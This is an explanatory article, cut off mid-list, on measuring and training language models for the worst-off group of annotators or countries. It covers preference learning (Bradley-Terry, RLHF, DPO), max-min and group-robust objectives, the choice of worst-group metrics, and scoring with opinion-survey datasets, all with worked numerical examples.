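# Measuring how well language models serve the worst-off group, using opinion surveys and preference data

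## What it means to measure alignment for the worst-off group

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of text. Developers then train it further to respond in the ways people want, which researchers call alignment. People want different things, but researchers usually report how well a model is aligned as a single average over everyone whose judgements were used in the test.

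Measuring alignment for the worst-off group replaces that average with a minimum. Researchers divide people into groups (by country, age, religion or stated taste, for example), score the model separately for each group, and take the lowest score. The group with that score is the worst-off group on the chosen measure. It is often a minority group, meaning one that supplies a small share of the people or of the data, but it need not be. For example, a model trained mostly on the judgements of one small country could serve most of the world worst. Since 2024, several research teams have published training methods meant to raise the lowest score and have reported that it rose. Judging these reports requires knowing where the scores come from.

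### From a preference pair to a trained model

Most of the raw material consists of preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a record of which one an annotator (a person who rates or compares responses) preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset that records who made each judgement. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that offices change hands, so a recent source is worth checking. The annotator preferred the second answer. Developers collect such comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

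To learn from comparisons, a developer needs a link between "this person chose that response" and some notion of quality. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward, a single number for how good response $y$ is as an answer to prompt $x$. Nobody observes it directly. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, turns two rewards into the probability of a choice:

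$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the first response has a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 1. Then the probability that an annotator prefers the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, since only the gap counts. (This looks like a technicality, but it causes trouble further on, when somebody wants to compare the rewards of two groups.)

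A reward model is a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The penalty for each pair is $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$. This is 0.31 when the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have a larger effect on training.

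The developer then tunes the language model itself to produce responses with high rewards:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, described by the probabilities it gives to possible responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the tuning. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the tuning tends to produce responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

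Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to the objective above, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the developer can replace the rewards in the penalty with the model's own log-ratios. Each training step then makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs the model currently orders wrongly.

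### How an average hides a group

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses to one prompt, A and B. Eighty always prefer A and twenty always prefer B. A reward model trained on all the comparisons together will learn that A wins 80% of the time, which under Bradley-Terry means a reward gap of $\log 4$, about 1.39. Tuning can then widen A's lead. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the exact solution has odds of $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1 in favour of A. That is 4 to 1 when $\beta$ is 1, and about a million to one when $\beta$ is 0.1, so in practice the model tuned with the smaller $\beta$ always gives A.

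Now score the model by the share of annotators who get the response they prefer. The table compares it with three alternatives.

| What the model does | The 80 | The 20 | Overall | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Always gives B | 0% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Gives A or B at equal odds | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives A to the 80 and B to the 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

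An overall score of 80% can look good even when twenty of a hundred annotators never get what they want. The score would be the same if all hundred annotators each chose A four times in five. Only a record of who made each judgement can distinguish the two cases. As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard formula assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, so training on the pooled pairs cannot account for the difference.

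The toy case generalises. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed that a single reward model fitted to pooled data predicts the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. They also derived a lower bound on the distance between the shared reward and a given group's own reward. The bound rises as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

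### The max-min objective

If the average is the problem, the obvious repair is to train for the minimum. Let $G$ be the set of groups and $S_g(\pi)$ the score of model $\pi$ with group $g$. The max-min objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g\in G}\; S_g(\pi)$$

The goal is to train the model whose lowest group score is highest. In the example, a single shared model, which gives every group the same answers, can only vary the frequency $q$ with which it answers A. It scores $q$ with the eighty and $1-q$ with the twenty, so the lower of the two scores is highest at $q=1/2$. Compared with always answering A, this raises the worst-off group's score by 50 points and lowers the overall score from 80% to 50%. A group-conditioned model, which receives the user's group along with the prompt, avoids this trade-off and scores 100% with everyone. The meaning of a reported gain therefore depends on which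 kind of model produced it.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), proposed the difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that Rawls meant the principle for economic institutions, subject to equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and identified the least advantaged by their income and prospects. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Equality of What?* (1979), describes a more general rule, which judges a state of affairs by the utility of its worst-off person. He notes that people often attribute this rule to Rawls, who in fact measured advantage by "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. Sen also describes a refinement, leximin, which breaks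 a tie between two worst-off positions by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on.

A max-min training method, like Rawls, gives priority to the lowest position. But it measures satisfied preferences, which are closer to the utility in Sen's version, so Sen's objections apply fairly directly. One is that leximin does not account for "how much" people gain or lose. It ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above 10 and 1, just as it ranks them above 4 and 1. Another is that it does not account for "how many" people gain or lose. If the annotators were split 99 to 1, the max-min answer for a shared model would still be $q=1/2$, and 99 people would lose half of what they had for the sake of one.

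Two more of Sen's cases show problems with using utility as the measure. A rule that equalises utility gives extra income to people who need champagne and caviar to be as content as others are with a sandwich and a beer. It also gives no extra help to a disabled person with a cheerful disposition, because his utility is not low. Annotators' ratings could easily mislead in a similar way. A group that is hard to please could look worst off even if the model serves it well, while poor service to a group that rates generously could go unnoticed.

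### From justice to machine learning

Machine learning arrived at the same formula from the side of statistics. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, a paper from 2018, cites Rawls alongside the literature on robust optimization, but the version that later work on language models builds on had a more practical worry, namely classifiers that rely on misleading cues. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which trains a model to minimise the loss (the error penalty) of whichever group has the highest loss:

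$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g\in G}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ for the loss and $P_g$ for the data of group $g$. Lower loss is better, so minimizing the largest group loss is the max-min goal with the sign reversed. One of their tests used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, with most waterbirds shown against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group.

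Sagawa and colleagues also tested group DRO on a second dataset, celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour. Ordinary training and group DRO under the same settings both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, because both models had already fitted the training data almost perfectly, leaving group DRO almost no training error to reduce. They then added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which keeps a model from fitting its training data so closely. Group DRO now reached 86.7%, while ordinary training with a strong penalty of the same kind reached 37.8%. The gain needed both the new objective and the penalty, but someone who compared only the final system with the ordinary baseline could have credited it to the objective alone.

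Each bird photograph has the same correct label for everybody, so a better classifier can raise accuracy for every group at once. But when two groups prefer opposite answers to the same prompt, a single shared model can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's, as in the 80/20 example.

In 2024, researchers applied both lines of work to preference learning. Chakraborty and colleagues based their objective on Sen's work on social choice. They fit one reward model per group and tune a single language model to maximise the lowest expected reward across the groups, with the usual KL penalty. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) build on group DRO and minimise the highest DPO loss over the groups. They acknowledge that this objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance.

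The choice between rewards and losses affects which group counts as worst off. The Bradley-Terry model determines only the gaps between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward in one group's model changes none of the predicted preferences but may change which group has the lowest reward. Setting each group's average reward to zero removes the ambiguity, but that is a decision about how to compare people, which more preference pairs can't settle. DPO losses avoid this problem because they depend only on the gaps. However, if a group's members split evenly on every pair, no model can bring that group's loss below $\log 2$, about 0.69, and training may keep giving the group most of the weight even when its loss can no longer fall.

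Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method to GRPO, but the abbreviation far more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm. The "group" in that algorithm is a set of responses that the model samples for one prompt, not a group of people, so a paper that reports training "with GRPO" usually makes no claim about the worst off.

Claims about the worst-off group rest on three sources of evidence. Opinion surveys record how people in different countries answered the same questions, and researchers compare a model's answers with each country's. Annotated preference data, such as PRISM, link each judgement to the person who made it, so researchers can score a model on each group's preference pairs separately. In synthetic group splits, a rule (such as preferring the shorter response) or a simulated annotator decides what each "group" prefers,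 so no groups need to be recruited. With any of the three, researchers can find that the lowest group score rose after training, but that alone does not show that the worst-off group improved.

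## Stating the claim: which groups, which model, which quantity

Whether training made a model better for its worst-off group depends on which groups researchers compare, whether the model is told which group it is answering, and what researchers compute from the scores. Depending on these choices, the claim can be true or false for the same data.

### Worst off, small and short of data

The main experiment by Ramesh and colleagues suggests that "minority", "under-represented" and "worst off" can describe different groups. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer. They took 572 items for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan, so the world's two most populous countries had the least data. The model did worst on Groups 2 and 5. If the group numbers follow the order of that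 list, these were Egypt and Japan, and the country with the most data was among the worst off.

Confusing these properties leads to the wrong remedy. When a group has too little data, the usual remedy is importance sampling, which gives each item a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group's data. Ramesh and colleagues tried it on two artificial groups. When the groups differed only in size, its results were fairly close to those of their own method. When the groups were equal in size but one was harder to learn, it had no effect, because equal sizes give equal weights. In the survey experiment, Groups 2 and 5 already had the lowest accuracy before the preference training began, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the base model.

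A model can also predict the opinions of large groups less accurately than those of small ones. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, predicted a population's opinions by having a language model generate several perspectives within each demographic group and then combining the groups. A group's error rose with its weight, and weighting all groups equally worked best overall.

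A small group that wants what everyone else wants is no worse off for being small, even though the lower bound from Chakraborty and colleagues rises as a group's share of the data shrinks.

### A shared compromise or separate answers

Chakraborty and colleagues tune one model that gives everyone the same answers. Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name or description to the prompt, so their model can answer an Egyptian and a Japanese user differently. Both teams describe their work as helping the worst-off group, but a claim about a shared model concerns how it compromises between groups that disagree, while a claim about a group-conditioned model concerns how well it has learned what each group wants.

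The max-min objective changes which answers are ideal for a shared model, as in the earlier example with 80 and 20 annotators, but it changes nothing for a group-conditioned model with no limit on what it can learn. Such a model can choose its answers for each group separately, so a model that is best for every group is also best for the average and the minimum. Ramesh and colleagues themselves prove a version of this, showing that for a given reward function, the solution to the ordinary KL-penalised objective also solves the max-min version.

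Any gain from max-min training of a group-conditioned model must therefore come from something that still makes the groups compete, such as shared parameters, a limited number of training steps or scarce data. This fits their remark that the method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard. A fair comparison also has to give the baseline the group label, because otherwise the result mixes the benefit of the label with that of the objective.

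Telling a model about a group may not make much difference to its answers, though. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of signalling a user's identity, including names, earlier dialogue and explicit descriptions. When the type of cue was the same, the model's responses changed in nearly the same way for Black and White users, with a correlation of about 0.98. When the group was the same but the type of cue differed, the correlation was only about 0.66. Explicit descriptions separated the two groups a little (a correlation of 0.89), while names and dialogue history hardly separated them (0.99). So a model tested with explicit labels could behave almost like a shared model with real users, who may reveal only a name.

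### Lowest score, gap or shortfall

Write $S_g(\pi)$ for the score of model $\pi$ with group $g$, and $S_g^\star$ for the best score the group could get from a model built for it alone. Researchers report at least three quantities:

$$\text{lowest score}=\min_g S_g(\pi),\qquad \text{gap}=\max_g S_g(\pi)-\min_g S_g(\pi),\qquad \text{largest shortfall}=\max_g\big[S_g^\star-S_g(\pi)\big]$$

Suppose the score is preference accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs that a model orders as the annotators did. A model built only for group A reaches 90% with that group, and the equivalent models for groups B and C reach 85% and 60%. The accuracy achievable for C is low because its members disagree with one another. A developer has a baseline model and three candidates to replace it.

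| | A (best 90) | B (best 85) | C (best 60) | Lowest score | Gap | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 15 (B) |
| Model 1 | 80 | 65 | 56 | **56** | 24 | 20 (B) |
| Model 2 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 | **20** | 20 (A) |
| Model 3 | 84 | 79 | 52 | 52 | 32 | **8** (C) |

A different model comes out best on each quantity. The baseline's worst-off group also depends on the quantity, since C has the lowest score but B is furthest below the score it could have had. Model 1 helped the worst-off group by 6 points if we track the lowest score, but did harm if we track the largest shortfall, which rose from 15 to 20.

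Model 2 has the smallest gap between groups, but it lowers group A's score by 15 points and leaves B's and C's unchanged. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They argue that many fairness methods for classifiers produce it because the methods measure fairness only as equality between groups. They object specifically to losses that do not produce a gain for anyone else. In cancer screening, for example, a system can equalise its detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve best. Model 1 also lowers A's score, but it raises C's, so whether the trade is worthwhile is open to debate.

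Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. In the example, a floor of 52 would exclude the baseline and Model 2, leaving the developer to choose between Models 1 and 3. Somebody would have to defend the choice of floor as a value judgement, which is probably better than leaving that judgement implicit in a formula.

A paper often uses more than one of these quantities. In their survey experiment, Ramesh and colleagues report the highest group loss and the gap between the best and worst groups. For the artificial groups, they also report a shortfall, which is the true reward of the best available action minus that of the action the trained model picks. Chakraborty and colleagues' main theorem is also about a shortfall, the reward a group loses when it gets the shared model instead of its own optimal one, but their algorithm instead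 raises the lowest expected reward. As Model 1 shows, a developer can raise the lowest score and increase the largest shortfall at the same time.

A shortfall is the difference between two rewards on the same group's scale, so the arbitrary constant that can change which group has the lowest reward cancels out. But calculating it requires knowing the ceiling $S_g^\star$. For artificial groups, researchers know the ceiling by construction. For real groups, they would have to train a dedicated model on each group's data, and if they train it badly, the ceiling comes out too low and the shortfall looks smaller than it is.

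### What a model should do when people disagree

These calculations all start from a score, and the right score depends on what the model is for. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works and separates three aims that researchers often treat as one. It illustrates the aims with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

- Covering views, or Overton pluralism: the answer sets out the positions that people actually hold, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping current access. A test checks whether any supported position is missing.
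- Following a stated perspective, or steerable pluralism: told to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model does so coherently. A test checks faithfulness to that condition.
- Matching response frequencies, or distributional pluralism: if 50% of people favour the first position, 30% the second and 20% the third, the model's answers should have the same shares.

A model can succeed at one of these aims and fail at the others, so the "worst group" has to be defined relative to an aim. Wu and Bodhwani also ask whose judgements define success: a whole population, countries and regions, or subgroups. Only 29 of the 70 works met their criteria for stating both an aim and a set of people, and these yielded 38 combinations: 4 for covering views, 16 for following a perspective and 18 for matching frequencies. All four works on covering views used a whole population as the reference,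 so nobody in that body of research had measured which group's views a model leaves out most often.

In Ramesh and colleagues' survey experiment, the training target differs from the stated goal. They describe the goal as aligning the model with each country's distribution of answers, but in training they treat the country's most popular answer as preferred and a randomly chosen other answer as rejected. If a country splits 55 to 45 on a question, a model that always gives the majority answer would rank the two answers correctly, even though 45% of the country disagrees with it.

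Even a perfect match of frequencies can conceal a failure if researchers check only the total. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two equally large groups and a yes-or-no question. In one group 80% of people say yes, and in the other 20% do. The model reverses them, predicting 20% and 80%. Overall, both the people and the model say yes 50% of the time. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, is therefore 0 for the population. Within each group it is

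$$\tfrac12\big(|0.2-0.8|+|0.8-0.2|\big)=0.6$$

A shared model that answered yes half the time to everybody would also have a distance of 0 overall, but only 0.3 in each group, so the group label doubled the error here. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether the label reduces the distance to the group's real answers, which would catch this problem. A model that merely responds to the label, perhaps with a stereotype, fails that check.

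### Who belongs in a group

Researchers usually form groups from the demographic details they already have, which limits what they can find. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared people's rankings of language models across three kinds of group. On average, a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. If the researchers had recorded only ethnicity, they would have seen less than half the variation they found across age groups.

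Combining attributes can reveal still more. Imagine a model that scores 90% with young women and older men but 50% with older women and young men, all four groups being equally large. Women average 70%, men 70%, the young 70% and the old 70%. The lowest score is 70% if researchers look at one attribute at a time, and 50% if they combine the two. This always goes in the same direction. Each broad group's average lies between the scores of its parts, so splitting groups further can lower the true minimum but never raise it. Two papers that report a "worst-group" score of 70% are comparable only if they divided people equally finely. (Finer groups also contain fewer people, so the estimates get noisier.)

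The same problem affects shortfalls. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025), an economics paper on policy targeting, describes a planner who judges each subgroup by the shortfall of the broader group that contains it. If treating everyone is the best policy for the broader group, the planner records a shortfall of zero for both subgroups, even if the treatment badly hurts one of them.

Scoring demographic groups is worthwhile only to the extent that their members share a view. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that demographic differences explain only part of the disagreement between annotators, and cites work on hate speech in which race helped predict disagreement but gender and education did not. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a later survey of the field, similarly concludes that group identity matters most in socially charged tasks, and not consistently in tasks such as judging how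 similar two words are. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), however, describes a dataset with low agreement among all annotators (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), in which many demographic groups still agreed strongly among themselves and differed significantly from the majority.

Whether a group label marks a shared perspective depends on the dataset, and researchers can test this before they train a model. *GRASP* (2023) proposes measuring how much members of a group agree with one another and how much they agree with outsiders. The label marks a shared perspective when members agree with one another clearly more than they do with outsiders. High agreement on both measures may only mean that the task is easy, while low agreement on both suggests that people disagree for reasons unrelated to the grouping.

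Another option is to let the data define the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues treat group membership as hidden and use expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between estimating which of several reward models best explains each person's choices and refitting those models. This can pick up shared tastes that no demographic label captures. But Wu and Bodhwani warn that a cluster can predict choices well without corresponding to any community, and they suggest checking whether it reappears when the data are resampled and holds for new questions. Researchers also can't recruit new members of a cluster without first collecting enough of their preferences to place them in it.

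Some disagreement will remain within groups however researchers draw them, and it limits what a group's score can mean. If 60% of a group prefer one response and 40% the other on every pair, no model that gives the whole group one ordering can exceed 60% accuracy. A score of 60% would then be the best possible result for this group but a poor one for a group whose members always agree. The score may also hide a worse-off subgroup, just as a population average can hide a worse-off group, because the same 40% might be in the minority on every pair.

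### A guarantee for every group at once

Most of these choices come together in a theoretical result from Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their model is group-conditioned, and the groups may overlap, so one user can count as a woman, a parent and a coffee expert. They measure a shortfall, written as a ratio called distortion:

$$\mathrm{Dist}_k(\pi)=\frac{W_k^\star}{W_k(\pi)}$$

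$W_k(\pi)$ is the average utility that members of group $k$ get from the model. $W_k^\star$ is the highest average they could get from a fixed lottery, which uses the same response probabilities for the whole group. A distortion of 1 means the model does as well as the group's best fixed lottery, and 1.25 means that lottery would give the group 25% more utility than the model does.

Developers can observe users' choices but not their utilities. Someone who slightly prefers tea and someone who can't stand coffee both choose tea. To get from choices to utilities, Brodkey and colleagues assume that every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa\,(U(a)-U(b))\big)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to each individual. $\kappa$ sets how reliably choices follow utilities and must be the same for everyone. They also assume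 one prompt with a fixed list of responses, one comparison per user, training users drawn from the population the model will serve, and group memberships that are available to the model both in training and in use. The model's response probabilities must stay within a set KL distance of a reference model's.

The algorithm keeps one lottery per group, answers each user with a mixture of the lotteries of the groups that user belongs to, and updates those lotteries after each comparison. The proof has two steps. With high probability, and for all groups simultaneously, no fixed lottery beats the model's answers by more than a small margin when members of the group compare them. This step does not need the assumption about utilities. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of users sampled from the group, so small groups get weaker guarantees, while adding more groups costs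 little. The choice formula then turns the margin into a statement about utility. With unlimited data, each group's distortion is at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\kappa}+1}{e^{\kappa}-1}$$

This factor is about 1.08 when $\kappa$ is 1, 2.07 when $\kappa$ is 4 and 5.0 when $\kappa$ is 10. The guarantee weakens as people choose more consistently, because a person who always picks the better option never reveals how much better it is. If a person sometimes picks the worse option, we can infer the size of the difference from how often they do so. No algorithm can improve on this factor in the worst case, where group membership reveals nothing about preferences.

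Informative groups do better, and a group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the model to give it. Otherwise, the guaranteed loss grows with the gap between what members would get if each received their own favourite and what they get from the best fixed lottery. This gap comes from disagreement within the group, plus any loss caused by the KL limit.

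Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated choice per person for training and other people's ratings for evaluation. They scored six overlapping groups, and the algorithm's highest distortion in any group averaged 1.08. The figure was 1.28 for a standard method that learns one lottery for everybody, 1.25 for the same algorithm without group labels, and 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random. Both population-wide methods raised average utility above the random level but lowered it for several groups, so whether that training helped depends on whether one looks at the average or at the worst-off group.

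The theorem provides little support for this experiment. With the study's settings and about 3,000 training users, the bound on the margin for a group containing a fifth of them is roughly 2.1, but no margin can exceed 1 anyway. The simulated choices also followed the ratings exactly except for ties, which is the limit where the distortion bound becomes infinite, as Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge. The advantage persisted with noisier choices (1.09 against 1.27 when $\kappa$ was 4). However, the researchers picked the groups by judgement after looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, partly for their unusual tastes, so the size of the gain may differ for groups chosen by someone else.

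A model can also have low distortion and still serve a minority badly, because the benchmark maximizes average utility. Suppose that in the group that splits 60 to 40, each member gets a utility of 1 from their preferred response and 0 from the other. The best fixed lottery always gives the majority's response, for an average utility of 0.6. A model that does the same has a distortion of exactly 1, yet 40% of the group never get the response they want.

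## Scoring groups with cross-cultural opinion surveys

Polling organisations measure how opinion splits within a group, such as 60 to 40, by putting thousands of questions to samples chosen to represent whole populations. Since 2023, researchers have used the results to score language models. Because the questions are multiple-choice, researchers can directly compare the probability a model gives each option with the share of respondents who chose it.

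### Two datasets built from polls

OpinionQA covers the United States. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) built it from 1,498 questions in 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, on topics such as guns, privacy and health. Each poll has thousands of respondents, and the data include each person's answers and demographic details, plus a weight that corrects for kinds of people the poll reached too often or too rarely. The researchers used these data to compute the share choosing each answer, both for all respondents and for 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

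The GlobalOpinionQA dataset is used to compare countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built it for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, combining 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey, an international research project on beliefs and values. The dataset stores each country's answer shares but no individual records.

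That difference in storage limits which groups can be identified as worst off. A researcher with individual records can combine attributes and score women over 65, but one with only country shares can't split Egypt by age or religion, so the worst-off group is always a whole country. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging within a country hides a lot of disagreement. Countries also answered different subsets of the questions, so one country may score lowest partly because its surveys included questions the model handles badly.

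### From a question to a score

This example uses an invented question about how much people trust their government, with four options from "a great deal" to "not at all". The scoring has four steps.

1. Give the model the question and its lettered options, and stop where the answer should begin.
2. Read the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next piece of text. Suppose these are 0.40, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.16, with the other 0.20 spread over everything else it might have written.
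3. Ignore everything else and rescale the four numbers to add up to one, which gives 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20.
4. Compare these with the group's answer shares, and average the result over all questions.

Santurkar and colleagues leave the "refused" option out of the comparison and look at refusal rates separately.

The fourth step needs a measure of distance between two sets of shares, $P$ and $Q$. Durmus and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each set with the midpoint between them:

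$$d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_i p_i\log_2(p_i/m_i)$. With logarithms to base 2 the distance runs from 0 to 1, and the similarity score is $1-d_{\mathrm{JS}}$.

This distance ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" gets the same score as one that always answers "not at all". For this reason Santurkar and colleagues chose the earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein distance), which is the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where work means the share moved times the number of steps it moves. For $N$ ordered options it equals

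$$W(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\big|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\big|$$

where $F_P(k)$ is the total share of the first $k$ options. The alignment score is $1-W/(N-1)$.

Now score the model from the example with two imaginary countries, X and Y.

| | Great deal | Fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Jensen-Shannon similarity | Earth mover's alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | | |
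| Country X | 10% | 60% | 10% | 20% | **0.58** | 0.87 |
| Country Y | 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 0.69 | **0.70** |

For country X, the midpoint is 30%, 40%, 10% and 20%. The two KL terms are 0.168 and 0.192. Their average is 0.180, which has a square root of 0.42, so the similarity is $1-0.42=0.58$. For the earth mover's distance, moving 40% of the answers by one step gives $W=0.4$ and an alignment of $1-0.4/3=0.87$. For country Y, moving 30% of the answers by three steps gives $W=0.9$ and an alignment of 0.70.

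Country X is worst off on the first measure and country Y on the second. Neither measure is wrong. The earth mover's distance makes sense for a scale and the Jensen-Shannon distance for options with no natural order. But a max-min method would work to help different countries depending on which one the researcher picked. (Some studies also leave out the square root. The similarities in the example would then be 0.82 and 0.90, so scores based on the divergence and on the distance are not comparable.)

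A model that gave every option 25% would score 0.68 and 0.76 with the two countries on Jensen-Shannon similarity, and 0.87 with both on earth mover's alignment. Its lowest score is higher than the example model's on both measures, even though its answers don't depend on the question. So when the lowest survey score rises, it is worth checking whether the model learned about the worst-off group or just spread its probabilities more evenly across the options.

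### What the scores showed before anyone trained on them

Santurkar and colleagues scored nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long superseded. Each of the 60 groups resembled the US population as a whole more closely than any of the models did. The table gives the earth mover's alignment of three OpenAI models with five political groups. Ada and davinci were trained only to predict text, while text-davinci-003 was also trained on human feedback.

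| | Very conservative | Conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.811 | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 | **0.791** |
| davinci | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | **0.768** |
| text-davinci-003 | **0.661** | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.711 |

text-davinci-003 scores lower than davinci with every group. The lowest score drops from 0.768 to 0.661, and the worst-off group changes from the very liberal to the very conservative. Much of the drop seems to come from overconfidence, since text-davinci-003 typically puts more than 99% of its probability on one option. The researchers also compared it with a version of each group's answers exaggerated so that the most popular option got nearly all the weight. It matched liberals and moderates well on this comparison, because it reproduces their majority view without the disagreement among them.

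Ada, a much smaller model than davinci, has the highest score in every column. It may again be benefiting from being vague, although the table alone can't show that.

Telling the models which group to answer for helped a little, but none of the gaps between groups disappeared. Santurkar and colleagues tested the models on 500 contentious questions for 22 groups, describing each group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question, they kept whichever description worked best. Because that choice used the group's real answers, the results overstate how well the models did.

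Durmus and colleagues found that an assistant model from Anthropic gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of people who speak these languages. Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers toward that country's, but sometimes too far. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked to answer as a Russian, so naming the country increased the error on that option from about 30 percentage points to about 43.

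Santurkar and colleagues offered OpinionQA as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". Researchers have since trained models on both datasets.

### How Group Robust Preference Optimization works

The max-min objective is awkward to optimise directly, because the worst-off group can change from one training step to the next. Ramesh and colleagues rewrite it with a weight $\alpha_g$ for each of the $K$ groups:

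$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_{g=1}^{K}\alpha_g\,L_g(\theta),\qquad \alpha_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g\alpha_g=1$$

$L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$'s preference pairs for a model with parameters $\theta$. For any fixed model, the weighted sum is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the problem is the same as before, but training can now shift the weights gradually. Each step goes as follows.

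1. Pick a group at random, with probability equal to its share $N_g/N$ of the data, and pick one of its preference pairs. Let $\ell$ be the model's loss on that pair.
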